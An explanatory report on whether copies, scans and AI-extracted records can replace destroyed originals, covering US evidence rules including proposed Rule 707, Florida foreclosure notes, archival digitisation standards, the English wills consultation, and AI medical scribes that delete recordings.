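| 1004 | Other evidence will do if, among other cases, all the originals are gone and the party offering the evidence did not lose or destroy them in bad faith. | The extract will do if the hospital shredded the cards in good faith. |
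| 1006 | A summary can prove the content of material too bulky to examine in court, if the other parties can examine or copy the originals or duplicates. | An extract from a million cards qualifies while the cards or scans exist. |

The printout is the easiest item to misuse. It is an original of the database only, and Rule 1002 requires the original of whichever document a party wants to prove the content of. The printout satisfies the rule when a hospital offers it to show what its database contains, but not when the hospital offers it to show what the clerk wrote. An extract isn't a duplicate of the card either, because it contains only selected facts and does not reproduce the document. Whether a full transcription is a duplicate is arguable, but courts do not usually treat a typed transcript as a duplicate of a recording, and the comparison seems fair.

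The remaining rules, 1004 and 1006, together produce an odd result. An organisation that keeps its scans and offers a summary under Rule 1006 must let its opponent check the scans for errors. An organisation that has destroyed everything in good faith can offer the same summary under Rule 1004 without producing any sources. According to the drafters' notes, Rule 1004 does not rank types of secondary evidence, so the court need not ask whether a better copy once existed. Routine destruction after scanning, under a written policy and with no lawsuit expected, would not normally amount to bad faith.

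Since 1951, long before these rules, a federal statute has let businesses use copies made in the regular course of business in court, and destroy the originals unless a law requires them to be kept. The statute covers photographs, microfilm and other processes that accurately reproduce the original. It therefore supports an organisation that replaces paper with good scans, but gives little support to one that keeps only extracted fields.

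Even after a court admits an extract, the jury can decide that it is too weak to believe. But the opponent has to persuade the jury without the original document, which would expose any mistake in the extract. Destroying the original therefore hurts both sides, including the opponent, who had no say in the decision.

### Proposed Rule 707

None of those rules deals with how an AI model arrives at its output. Since 2023, a committee of judges and lawyers that advises the federal courts on evidence has been trying to fill this gap. Its proposed Rule 707 covers "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert witness. If the output would count as expert testimony had a person given it, it would have to meet Rule 702's standards for experts: sufficient facts, reliable methods, and reliable application of those methods to the case. Law360 reported that the first version exempted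 the output of basic scientific instruments.

The proposal drew two public hearings and more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a public-interest law group, objected that "machine-generated evidence", taken literally, includes a computer printout. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant because existing rules on experts already covered the issue. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that the problem already existed, especially in criminal cases.

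The committee rewrote the rule in May 2026, and the new draft refers to "artificial intelligence" instead of machines in general (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party would also have to give its opponent reasonable notice. In the draft note, the committee asks judges to consider which records a system keeps, which it deletes, and whether anybody can reproduce or audit the output. An organisation that had kept its scans could easily show that its output can be reproduced or audited.

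Much extraction would still fall outside Rule 707. A witness who reads out a typed address isn't giving expert testimony, so the rule wouldn't apply to software that does the same. A specialist who deciphers faded handwriting, or a pharmacist who explains what "gr. ½" meant in 1956, may well be giving expert testimony. If so, the rule would apply to software that does the hardest readings, where checking matters most, but not to software that misreads a digit on a clean form.

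Furman's report also separates authenticity from reliability, as archivists do. Under the current rules, a party can authenticate computer output by showing that a system produces an accurate result, or with a certificate from a qualified person. The party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party claims. The committee's draft note warns that such a certificate covers authenticity but does not assure reliability. A hospital could therefore properly certify that a printout came from its database without proving anything about the dose.

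Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. In June 2026 the advisory committee's parent body sent it back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The advisory committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* proposed that the symposium ask whether a party can meaningfully test AI evidence at trial with no expert to cross-examine. By early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that even a revived rule would be more than three years from taking effect.

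Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, would instead extend the definition of hearsay to AI statements. The abstract of his article, reproduced in Solum (2026), *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, locates the gap in testimony by non-expert witnesses who repeat what an AI system "told" them. Witnesses generally can't repeat what another person told them, because that is hearsay. Furman's committee thinks the hearsay rule is a poor fit, since its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a model. Bellin answers that the hearsay rules also contain a developed set of exceptions for sorting trustworthy statements from the rest.

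Annie Tranter's card shows how his approach might work. The card is hearsay, but an existing exception admits statements in documents from before 1998 once a party establishes that the documents are authentic. If the software's reading of the card were also hearsay, the hospital would need a separate ground for admitting it. That seems right, because the clerk and the software can each make a mistake.

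The committee is also holding a draft rule on deepfakes, which are convincing AI-made forgeries, in case courts need it. In a survey of federal judges, only fifteen reported dealing with the issue. Under the draft, a party who claims an item was fabricated with AI must first produce evidence. The side offering the item must then show that it is more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than usual. If a hospital kept the paper card, a forensic examiner could test the ink, much as Mabillon examined parchment, but a hospital with only a scan would have to depend on records of who had held the file, which is Jenkinson's kind of proof.

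### English and Canadian law

English civil courts are much less strict about copies. Under the Civil Evidence Act 1995, a party can prove a statement in a document by producing a copy, whether or not the document still exists, if the copy is authenticated in a way the court approves. The copy can be any number of removes from the original. The Act defines a copy as anything onto which information from the document has been copied, directly or indirectly, by any means. An AI extract could probably qualify, although it isn't a duplicate under the American rules.

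In 2001 the Court of Appeal went further in Bruce Springsteen's copyright case over imported CDs of his early recordings. Some of the documents behind his claim to the copyrights were missing, and the importer argued that he could not use other evidence to prove their contents. The court rejected this and declared that the best evidence rule no longer applied. A judge now decides how much weight the other evidence deserves. When a statement is hearsay, the 1995 Act directs the judge to consider, among other things, whether it has passed through several hands and whether it is an edited account. Both points count against an extract, so an English court may admit a poor copy but give it little or no weight.

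Under the Canada Evidence Act, a federal law, a party can satisfy the best evidence rule for an electronic document by proving the integrity of the system that recorded or stored it. Courts may consider recognised standards for keeping such records. Duranti has chaired the Canadian standards committee on electronic records as documentary evidence since 2015, according to a symposium programme from the University of Macerata (2025). Proving system integrity suits emails and accounts that began as electronic files. For a database that software filled from paper cards, it covers what happened after the software read the cards, but not what happened before.

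### Florida's missing mortgage notes

In foreclosure cases around the financial crisis of 2008, some organisations treated scans as enough and some courts disagreed. An American home buyer signs a mortgage, which gives the lender a claim on the house, and a promissory note, which is the promise to repay. Lenders sold many of these loans, often several times, and bundled them into securities. When borrowers stopped paying, the companies trying to foreclose often did not produce the notes. Florida had about 456,000 foreclosure cases pending by the end of 2009, according to an estimate in the Florida Supreme Court's *Final Report and Recommendations on Residential Mortgage Foreclosure Cases* (2009).

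A task force set up by the court complained that many law firms routinely alleged that the note was lost. In a 2009 letter objecting to some of the proposed reforms, the Florida Bankers Association explained that the lender's paper note "was deliberately eliminated to avoid confusion" as soon as it was converted to an electronic file (quoted in Naked Capitalism's *FUBAR Mortgage Behavior*, 2010).

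This is a rare public admission that an industry had taken to scanning and shredding high-value documents, but it is weak evidence of how often lenders did so. The association was defending its members' lawyers' habit of pleading a lost note as a fallback, and a firm that does this in every case may well have the note in a vault. Naked Capitalism, a financial blog, used the letter to support a different charge, that lenders had never passed the notes on properly when they sold the loans. Either failing leaves a company without a note, and no court counted how many cases came from each.

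The scans were probably good enough to show what borrowers had promised. But a promissory note is usually a negotiable instrument, like a cheque, and the right to collect generally goes with possession of the signed paper. If copies gave the same right, two companies could each demand payment of the same debt. Florida's evidence code therefore excludes negotiable instruments from its rule that duplicates are as good as originals, so even perfect scans would not have helped the banks.

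A company without the note could still sue under a Florida statute on lost, destroyed and stolen instruments if it could prove the note's terms and its own right to enforce them. The court also had to protect the borrower against a later claim by someone else who had the paper note. In *State Street Bank v. Lord* (2003), a Florida appeal court refused to let a bank enforce a lost note because neither the bank nor the company that assigned it the loan had ever possessed the note. The legislature relaxed this requirement in 2004, so that a buyer of the loan could rely on an earlier owner's possession.

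Another risk is that, under the commercial code American states share, a lender can cancel a debt by intentionally destroying the note. A bank that shreds a note after scanning it does not intend to forgive the loan, and courts generally look for that intention, but the borrower's lawyer could still argue that the debt was cancelled, an argument the bank could have avoided by keeping the note.

Florida responded by asking for better proof of possession. In 2010 its Supreme Court began requiring companies to verify their residential foreclosure complaints. In 2013 the legislature added a duty to certify possession of the original note. Jimerson Birr's *Certification of Original Promissory Note is Required to Bring a Mortgage Foreclosure* (2020) describes this duty for lenders. A company that has lost the note must swear an affidavit showing a clear chain of endorsements, transfers and assignments.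 This chain is close to Jenkinson's line of custodians, but it is sworn under penalty of perjury. Courts can also require a bond or an indemnity so that the borrower doesn't pay twice.

Few records work like a promissory note, which gives its holder the right to be paid. Nobody's right to treatment ever depended on holding Annie Tranter's card, and a court would accept a good scan of it. But the Florida cases, in which banks kept the information from their notes and shredded the originals, show that an organisation must consider what a document does as well as what information it contains before replacing it.

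A lender doesn't need a paper note if the note was electronic from the start. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Court Affirms Electronic Notes are Enforceable in Florida* describes a case in which a Florida appeal court allowed foreclosure on an electronic note that two borrowers had signed in April 2008. State law recognises such a note if the borrower agreed to the electronic form and the system reliably shows who controls the single authoritative copy. A lender cannot turn a paper note into an electronic one by scanning it, because the borrower agreed to paper.

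## Sufficiency: when a source may be destroyed after copying

If a lender shreds a promissory note, a court may find that the lender's scan is not enough. Promissory notes have their own law, but few other documents do, so holders of those other documents need a general test for when a copy will do. A copy is sufficient if it is good enough that the holder may lawfully destroy the source, even if it is not complete enough for every later use.

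### American rules for paper records

Two documents govern which paper records US federal agencies may destroy after scanning. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Electronic Records Management* (2009), which the National Archives (NARA) has amended several times since, sets out how good the digital version must be. General Records Schedule (GRS) 4.5 authorizes agencies to destroy the paper. The requirements are much stricter for permanent records, which must eventually go to NARA, than for temporary ones, which agencies will destroy anyway.

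For temporary records, the regulation sets only general conditions. The digital version must capture all the information in the source, include every page or part, and serve every purpose the source served, including proof of transactions. The agency can design its own validation process but must document it.

Detailed image standards have applied to permanent paper records since 2023. Modern typed or printed documents must be scanned at 300 pixels per inch or more, and photographs and papers with fine detail at 400 or more. Scans must be in greyscale or colour, and in colour wherever grey would lose something a reader needs. A strictly black-and-white scan that dropped the pencilled ¼ from Annie Tranter's card would therefore fail. The permitted compression methods do not include JBIG2, the format behind the Xerox fault.

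The agency first confirms that every file opens and has the right format and resolution. Staff then inspect a random sample of ten records or a tenth of each batch, whichever is larger, or follow another statistically valid plan. If 1% or more of the sample fails, they must find the cause, correct or rescan the affected records and inspect again. If less than 1% fails, they must still trace and correct the errors but need not repeat the inspection. Since one failure in 100 is already 1%, a sample with any errors must contain more than 100 records to avoid a second inspection.

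Staff must also compare the copies with the paper to confirm that nothing is missing, and look for envelopes and attached notes. When the project ends, employees who took no part in the quality inspections validate the result. The digital version then becomes the permanent record, and the agency must dispose of the paper unless it has a legal or business reason to keep it.

The permission in GRS 4.5 does not extend to permanent records from before 1950, to records with "intrinsic value", or to media without digitisation standards, such as X-ray film. NARA's *GRS 4.5, Digitizing Records* (2025), a draft revision of the schedule, explains that the 1950 cutoff comes from the Federal Records Act, which Congress passed that year and which established modern recordkeeping in the government. NARA wants to assess older records itself. If Annie Tranter's hospital had been a federal one and its cards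 permanent records, her 1956 card would have been six years too recent for the pre-1950 exclusion.

A record has intrinsic value if its original physical form is the only acceptable form in which to preserve it. Andrew Potter's essay on records policy, *The Last Appraisal* (2026), dates the formal doctrine to 1982, soon after a federal agency had pushed for large-scale microfilming of government records. Archivists meant the doctrine as a narrow exception to a general rule that allowed destruction after copying. Potter points out that the rule is now applied far more routinely, while the exception has stayed narrow.

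### Scans, transcriptions and extracts under the rules

The standards for permanent records call for images in approved formats such as TIFF and PDF/A. They do not require text recognition, though agencies may use it for their own purposes. An agency that kept only AI-extracted fields from permanent records would not meet the standards.

The rules for temporary records are slightly looser, because the Code of Federal Regulations defines digitizing as converting paper or analog records into electronic ones and does not require an image. An extract still could not replace the source, since it captures only some of the information. A full transcription is a closer case. An agency could argue that transcribing a typed memo loses nothing if every word is kept, but it would struggle to argue this for a signed form, because the copy has to prove what the form proved.

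As of July 2026, the regulation did not mention AI extraction. The closest American rule is in GRS 5.2, which lets agencies destroy paper forms used only for data entry, a type of "intermediary" record. An agency therefore needs to know whether a paper is a source record or an intermediary one. NARA describes source records as the copies that staff used for agency business, and intermediary records as material for creating a later record. Nurses on Ward 6 used Annie Tranter's card to give drugs, so it was a source record, and a federal hospital would need a proper scan before shredding it. If the card had been used only for typing in data, the hospital might not need to keep the card or a scan.

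This distinction worked well when typing was expensive and agencies typed up only documents designed for that purpose. AI makes it cheap to turn any old file into database rows, so an agency might call its files input for the new database to avoid the image standards. NARA's wording seems to rule this out for files that staff had already used as records, but its examples are manually entered paper forms and electronic data, and none involves AI.

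Other countries' rules also assume a copy that reproduces the document. In New South Wales, destroying a state record without authority is an offence. The general authority for copied originals applies only if the agency meets its conditions, which include keeping the originals long enough for quality control. An agency that destroys the originals before checking the scans therefore breaks the law, even if every scan is perfect.

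RESISCAN, a technical guideline from Germany's federal office for information security, covers replacement scanning. It grades the safeguards by how much harm a lost, altered or leaked document would do, and it expects an organisation to document its scanning process. Following it does not give an organisation permission to destroy anything, so the organisation must establish separately that the law allows destruction. The guideline helps most when a scan is needed as evidence. Under German civil procedure, a public authority's scan of an official document can carry the same weight as the document if the authority followed the state of the art and confirmed that the two match in appearance and content. An authority would find it hard to confirm this for database fields, which do not look like the document.

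### What a clean sample shows

All these rules depend on comparing copies with their sources, but in a large collection people can usually compare only a sample. Suppose clerks draw 3,000 of the hospital's ten million extracted fields at random, check each against its card and find no errors.

If a share p of all the fields is wrong, the chance that 3,000 randomly drawn fields are all correct is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about one field in a thousand is wrong, which still allows up to 10,000 wrong fields in the database. The true number could be much lower, even zero, but the sample cannot show that.

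A shortcut called the rule of three gives the same answer. After n checks without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. To lower the limit to 1,000 wrong fields, the clerks would need 30,000 error-free checks. If they find one error in the 3,000 checks, the limit rises to nearly 16,000 wrong fields.

The calculation assumes that the clerks draw each field independently from the whole collection. Fetching a card takes longer than reading it, so they would rather check all ten fields on each of 300 cards. This matters because a card that is faded or in difficult handwriting may have several wrong fields, while most cards have none.

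Survey statisticians adjust for such grouping with a number called the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the number of fields the clerks check on each card, and ρ measures how strongly errors on the same card go together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The hospital divides its sample size by the design effect to find out how many independent checks the sample is worth:

| How errors group on cards (ρ) | Design effect | 3,000 clean checks are worth | Upper limit on wrong fields |
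|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 545 | 55,000 |
| 1 | 10 | 300 | 100,000 |

Sampling by the box is even riskier. Suppose the cards fill 1,000 boxes, and the software has misread all 10,000 fields in one box because the clerk who filled in its cards had unusual handwriting. If the checkers choose 3,000 fields at random from the whole collection, there is a 95% chance that at least one will come from the bad box. If they instead pick 30 boxes at random and check 100 fields in each, the chance is 3%. With either method, if they missed the bad box, they would report "3,000 fields checked, no errors".

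The American image standards guard against this by sampling every batch, though this is less effective when batches are small. If five images in a batch of 100 are bad, a random sample of ten will miss all of them 58% of the time. For a million cards, however, a tenth is 100,000, and if none of those had a bad image, the upper limit for the whole collection would be about 30 bad images. An organisation that checked its extracted fields as thoroughly as federal agencies must check permanent scans would have a far stronger case for relying on them than one that checked a few thousand. But it would have to read 100,000 cards with ten fields each, and so would lose much of the saving from using software.

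### Self-validation and the patent office

An agency that wants to free storage space has an incentive to accept its own scans. Potter (2026), in *Who Validates the Validator?*, objects that under GRS 4.5 no outside archivist looks at the paper records before the agency destroys them. According to Potter, the Netherlands, France and Spain require an external archival decision about the physical record before destruction.

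NARA limits what American agencies can do, and Potter does not claim otherwise. NARA wrote the standards, approves the schedules that list which records are permanent, and can investigate afterwards. But once the paper has been shredded, investigators cannot compare the scans with it.

Some of Potter's evidence comes from NARA's survey of agencies for 2024, in which 86% reported using the digitisation standards but only 71% reported having a process to validate the results. At least 15% were therefore using the standards without a process for confirming that their scans met them. The survey did not cover how thorough the processes were, or whether agencies without one had destroyed any paper, so it is evidence of a risk of bad replacements but not that any took place. The timing may explain part of the gap, because NARA's standards took effect in June 2023 and agencies had until the end of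 June 2024 to move their permanent records to electronic form.

A copy that is sufficient when the source is destroyed may fall short of a later standard. In 1999 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear power plants, received permission to scan permanent records and destroy the paper. The new standards did not mention such older permissions. NARA staff assured the commission that its records would be exempt, but the commission reported that more than four million of them could not be rescanned because the paper no longer existed.

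Potter opens with a case against the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), and NARA's *Unauthorized Disposition of Federal Records*, a public list of investigations, confirms the basic facts. NARA opened the case on 15 April 2021 over the "destruction of permanent hard-copy trademarks after digitization" and closed it on 17 April 2024 with the finding "Founded". The case shows that an agency destroyed permanent records after scanning them. It is little evidence of how self-validation works under the present rules, because they took effect more than two years after NARA opened the case.

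Potter's more recent case is less clear. In October 2023 NARA staff learned that the customs service had been scanning and destroying trade records under a schedule that NARA had not yet approved. NARA closed the case as unfounded in January 2024, although its entry describes the destroyed originals as suitable for permanent retention.

The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Request for Records Disposition Authority* (2008) made some trademark files permanent, including those for tribal insignia and for marks with more than thirty years of active registration. It classed papers that staff scanned into the office's systems as "feeder records", which were not permanent and could be destroyed once staff verified that the official electronic file had received them. Officials who followed this schedule may have believed that the scan was the permanent record and the paper was only its input. An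 agency could make the same argument today for destroying files that an AI model has turned into a database.

USPTO's *Establishment of a One-Year Retention Period for Trademark-Related Papers* shows that the office also gave people time to object. From September 2011, it kept scanned papers for a year, or longer if a trademark's applicant or owner had asked for a correction to the electronic record. This was a sensible check, because owners know their files and are harmed if a page is missing. But it relied on owners looking within the year, and they have little reason to look when their registration is running smoothly.

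A year was also too short for the office to apply its own test of permanence. Nobody can tell after one year which registrations will still be active after thirty, so the office was shredding papers from files that would later qualify as permanent. Those files would contain only scans, whatever their quality.

USPTO's *Franconia repository closing*, a notice about a former storage site for paper files, says the office has destroyed most paper trademark files and moved a small number to NARA or federal storage. Anyone who thinks a document is missing from the electronic record can email the office. Staff can no longer check the paper originals of most files, so a correction will usually depend on someone else having a copy.

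More recently the office has argued for keeping paper. In answers for NARA's *Senior Agency Official for Records Management 2023 Annual Report* (2024), it said its permanent records from before 2003 were still on paper and had historic value in that form. In October 2022 it had asked for an exception to the government's deadline for electronic records, and it was still waiting for NARA's reply.

In its 2025 draft, NARA proposed one kind of outside check. Many agencies had scanned permanent records before any standards existed, and the draft would let them destroy the paper even where the scans fall short, provided the scans are complete and NARA's own staff have first accepted them into its custody. NARA argued that making agencies rescan everything was not in the taxpayer's interest. For projects whose scans met the standards, agencies could still destroy the paper on their own judgement.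 Extending the outside check to a sample of those projects would answer much of Potter's objection without an inspection of every page.

### The plan to destroy old wills

In England and Wales, a will becomes open to the public after a court grants probate, the legal authority to deal with a dead person's estate. The courts service has kept the paper wills since 1858, and its archive now holds about 110 million documents, including supporting papers. In December 2023 the government proposed to digitise them and destroy most of the originals. The Ministry of Justice's *Storage and retention of original will documents* (2023) suggested keeping the scans permanently and the paper wills for 25 years, except those of famous people, which would be kept longer.

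Nearly 1,600 people and organisations responded to the consultation. Most were members of the public, many of them family historians, and the large majority opposed destroying any wills. In January 2025 the government dropped the plan and published its reasons in the Ministry of Justice's *Storage and retention of original will documents* (2025). People who respond to such a consultation are likely to care about old wills already, so the number of responses is weak evidence. The arguments are more useful, because the ministry had stated its premises clearly enough to test.

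#### Equivalence

The ministry held that a modern scan keeps every relevant mark on a will, with signatures, corrections and margin notes as visible as on paper. Respondents cited existing copies with missing or blurred material. They also mentioned notes attached with paperclips, which an operator can overlook as easily as the back of a letter.

Some historical researchers received faulty copies of wills and asked for new ones, which were fine. This is the strongest evidence in the consultation for keeping the paper, although the Ministry of Justice mentions it only in brackets. The copies were not equivalent to the wills, and the errors could be corrected because the wills still existed.

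#### Satisfied users

Since 2021 the courts service has digitally copied all new wills, and older wills when someone asked for a copy. The ministry reported that this was entirely satisfactory for users, and therefore doubted the need to keep the originals.

The paper originals still existed when those users relied on scans, so their experience is evidence about scanning but not about destroying the originals. They may also have been satisfied with incomplete copies. Someone who receives a clear scan of a will without its codicil, a later amendment on a separate sheet, would not know that anything was missing. Few people who order a copy want to challenge the will, so we learn little from two or three years of satisfied users about the cases where the original matters most.

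#### Use in court

The ministry's claim that courts and parties could rely on a scan to challenge a will just as well as on the paper is true for many disputes. For example, a good scan will answer a question about what the will says about the house. The claim is wrong for forgery cases, because forensic tests need the paper itself.

The ministry also thought that the chance to challenge a will usually expired within a tiny fraction of the time since 1858. Respondents pointed out that a probate claim based on fraud has no statutory time limit. Such claims are rare after 25 years but do happen. Many wills also set up trusts that last for decades, and the will may be needed to trace beneficiaries.

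The ministry looked at how long courts keep other papers, from two years for probate application forms to a hundred for divorce records, and judged that 10 to 12 years would be reasonable for wills. It then raised the figure to 25 because of the sentiment attached to them. The proposed period did not come from evidence about disputes.

Lawyers were more willing than historians to accept destroying the paper. Many agreed that a digital copy of equal quality could become the permanent record after a long enough delay, and most based the delay on how long somebody might realistically want forensic tests. Their suggestions ran from 12 to 125 years. The Chancery Bar Association, whose members handle disputes over trusts and estates, chose 125 because a trust can legally last that long. A delay also gives people time to find bad scans while staff can still rescan the paper, but a bad scan of a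 will that nobody requests would go unnoticed however long the delay.

Respondents also questioned whether ministers could make the change without a new Act of Parliament. The ministry preferred to use the Electronic Communications Act 2000, which allows ministers to replace paper with electronic storage only if they consider the result "no less satisfactory". Most who answered this question did not think a scan met that test, though some lawyers considered a scan and its paper original equal in law. The government said it kept an open mind.

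#### Famous people

The exception for famous people was meant to serve the same purpose as intrinsic value in the American rules, but it depended on the person's reputation rather than on the document. Respondents called it elitist and cited the nurse Mary Seacole and the mathematician Alan Turing, whose achievements were fully recognized only long after their deaths. Like the trademark schedule, the plan was flawed because officials would have had to decide which originals to keep before they could know which met the criterion.

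#### Cost

Storage costs about £4.5 million a year, a large and growing sum for one archive but only roughly 4p per document. The ministry had to compare this with the cost of replacing the paper. It had not prepared an impact assessment, and respondents asked what digitising the older wills would cost.

Destroying an old will after copying it would save money only if scanning it, checking the copy and preserving the file permanently cost less than about £1.17. That is the present value of paying 4.1p every year for ever at 3.5% a year, the British Treasury's usual rate for comparing present and future costs. A contractor could probably do this for a loose typed page. A fragile, handwritten Victorian will of several sheets could easily cost more, especially with the careful checking needed before destruction.

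The case for destroying the paper is better for wills proved since 2021, because the courts service has already paid to scan them. But the plan would have kept the originals for 25 years, so the saving on each would be worth only about 50p today. The government still has to pay for storage, and it is considering fees for inspecting wills to offset the cost.

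## Retention: recordings deleted after machine transcription

Retention is how long an organisation keeps a record before destroying it or passing it to an archive. A retention rule can set a minimum period, to preserve evidence, or a maximum, to keep private information from accumulating. These aims conflict when a recording, such as one of a doctor's visit, may be kept only until software has transcribed it. Deleting the audio protects the people who spoke, but it also removes the only full check on the transcript's accuracy.

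The conflict is sharpest with AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. According to Physicians Practice (2026), an American trade magazine, four in five physicians now use AI at work, about twice the 2023 share, and documentation tools account for much of the increase.

### How an error reaches the note

An AI scribe usually records the conversation, transcribes it and summarises the transcript as a draft note. The clinician edits and signs the draft. The clinic or its supplier then deletes the recording, and often the transcript too.

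| Stage | How an error can enter | Who could still catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | An interpreter leaves out something the patient said | A listener who knows both languages and has the recording |
| Transcript | The software mishears a word or invents a sentence | The clinician from memory, or anyone with the recording |
| Draft note | The software omits a symptom or adds an examination | The clinician from memory, or anyone with the recording or transcript |
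| Sign-off | The clinician overlooks an error or adds one | Anyone with the recording, or a patient who reads the note |
| After deletion | Another clinician copies the error into a referral letter | The patient from memory, or someone with an independent record |

*Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, a simulation published in July 2026, tested two scribes on 20 interpreter errors. One scribe carried 11 of them into the note and the other carried 12. Ten of the errors were in interpreting the patient's own words, and of these one scribe carried over eight and the other all ten. A doctor who needs an interpreter can't notice such an error, and the recording is the only record of what the patient actually said.

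Transcription errors are harder to catch than errors in the summary. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, describe a note that listed cetirizine, an antihistamine, instead of Cetraben, a skin cream. If a scribe makes that mistake while transcribing, its note and transcript will match, and only the audio or someone's memory can reveal the error.

### The Nabla dispute

The best-known argument about deleted recordings began with Whisper, a speech-recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested it on 13,140 short clips from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They ran the clips through Whisper twice in spring 2023. Invented text tended to differ between runs, so they checked by hand the clips whose two transcriptions differed.

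Whisper invented text for 187 clips, or 1.4%, and did so in both runs for 125 of them, making 312 faulty transcriptions. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", and Whisper added instructions for softened butter in one run and egg wash in the other. About 38% of the faulty transcriptions contained something potentially harmful, such as violence, an invented relative or a made-up illness. Invented text was more common for speakers with aphasia (1.7% of clips, against 1.2% for the others), probably because they pause for longer. The method could not detect invented text that was identical in both runs, so the true rate may be higher.

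Burke and Schellmann (October 2024) reported for the Associated Press, in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, that over 30,000 clinicians had started using a Whisper-based scribe from Nabla. Schellmann was a co-author of the Whisper study. Nabla estimated that its tool had transcribed seven million medical visits. Its chief technology officer said it erased the audio for "data safety reasons", so nobody could compare a transcript with the conversation. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected: "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth."

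Nabla (2024) replied that it had trained its own version of Whisper on 7,000 hours of medical recordings. Its software also split each draft note into single facts and kept only those it could confirm from the transcript and the patient's context. That check can catch errors in the summary, but a sentence invented during transcription would pass it. Nabla also argued that storing every recording by default would create more ethical and privacy problems than it solved. A clinician could choose to store the audio of a particular visit if the employer allowed it and the patient agreed. Otherwise, Nabla relied on the clinician to review the note soon after the visit, while they still remembered it well.

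Two days later Nabla reported that reviewers had checked its model's output on the 187 clips three times and found no invented text. This is good evidence that Nabla had fixed those failures, since Whisper still invented text on 12 of the clips in December 2023. It is much weaker evidence about how often Nabla's model invents text, because the researchers had selected the clips for Whisper's failures and another model may fail on different ones. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies also invented nothing on these clips. Even if the 187 had been a random sample, finding no failures would be consistent with a true rate of up to 1.6% by the rule of three, which is higher than Whisper's 1.4% on the full set.

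Nabla could have tested its model on all 13,140 clips or on a sample of real consultations. Because it had erased the audio, it could not check the transcripts of the seven million visits, apart from any visits that clinicians had chosen to store.

*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which a later version of Whisper, large-v3, still produced text for 40.3% of clips that contained no speech. Consultations include silences, for instance while a doctor examines a patient, though the test doesn't show how many consultation transcripts contain invented text. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) adds that developers have trained other speech models on Whisper's output, which could pass on its faults.

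### Errors in notes, and errors that clinicians catch

Fox and colleagues had three commercial scribes write 565 notes from the same 142 consultations, some of them acted and others scripted for the study. AI models searched the notes for errors, and other runs of AI models then tried to refute each one. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. Two clinicians who checked small samples of these errors upheld 20 of 21 and 12 of 12. Some notes of telephone calls described a physical examination. In another consultation, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the note listed an allergy to aspirin. A later doctor who listened to the recording would have known to ask again, though the recording couldn't have settled whether the patient was allergic.

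The 31.3% depends heavily on how strict the reviewers were. In a sample of 115 notes, reviewers found errors in 28% under the strict standard and in 97% under a lenient one, which counted anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The scribes also had no access to patient records, which might have prevented them from inventing names, sexes and dates. Excluding those errors lowers the 31.3% to 24.8%. Fox works for Composo, a company that evaluates AI systems, but the team published its prompts and findings for others to check.

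Doctors found fewer problems in their own drafts. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which doctors rated 356 AI drafts. They found omissions in 18%, invented content in 11.5%, and errors that could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected them in 5.3%. If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the pilot's 7,545 drafts had such an error.

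Whether deletion is safe depends largely on how many of those errors the doctors corrected before signing. Neither study measured this, and Fox and colleagues call it the obvious next step. In the Davis pilot's 960 notes with editing data, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. They may have read the untouched notes and found them correct, since they had no complaint about 68% of the drafts they rated. Heavy editing may also be a matter of style. If the doctors caught 95% of the 400 dangerous errors, about 20 entered patients' records, and if they caught 70%, about 120 did. A hospital that has deleted its recordings can't check how many errors its doctors missed.

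Doctors also make mistakes in their notes, and the evidence on how AI notes compare is mixed. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, assessors compared 18 pairs of outpatient notes. The AI notes scored higher overall but slightly lower on accuracy. Fox and colleagues cite a larger comparison in which blinded raters scored eleven AI scribes below human note-takers on every measure. They also cite one company's evaluation of its own product, which found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes on the same visits.

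### Retention periods in 2026

UCSF Health, a hospital system in San Francisco, tells patients that it permanently deletes recordings within 30 days. Suppliers' policies vary. Twofold never stores the audio and keeps the transcript until the clinician deletes it, which the company says most clinicians want to do once they have signed the note. SigmaMD deletes the audio after a limited period but keeps the transcript in the patient's record. Without the audio, a reader can check the summary against the transcript but can't check whether the software misheard a drug name. Athelas' *Scribe retention policy* lets each clinic set the retention period, and the company keeps everything if the clinic doesn't set one.

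Hospitals seldom publish their retention policies. IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a prostate cancer group's summary of a medical journal article by Katherine Goodman and Daniel Morgan, reports that most American institutions, perhaps all, delete transcripts once the note is final. Goodman and Morgan formed this impression from conversations with colleagues and professional networks, not from a count.

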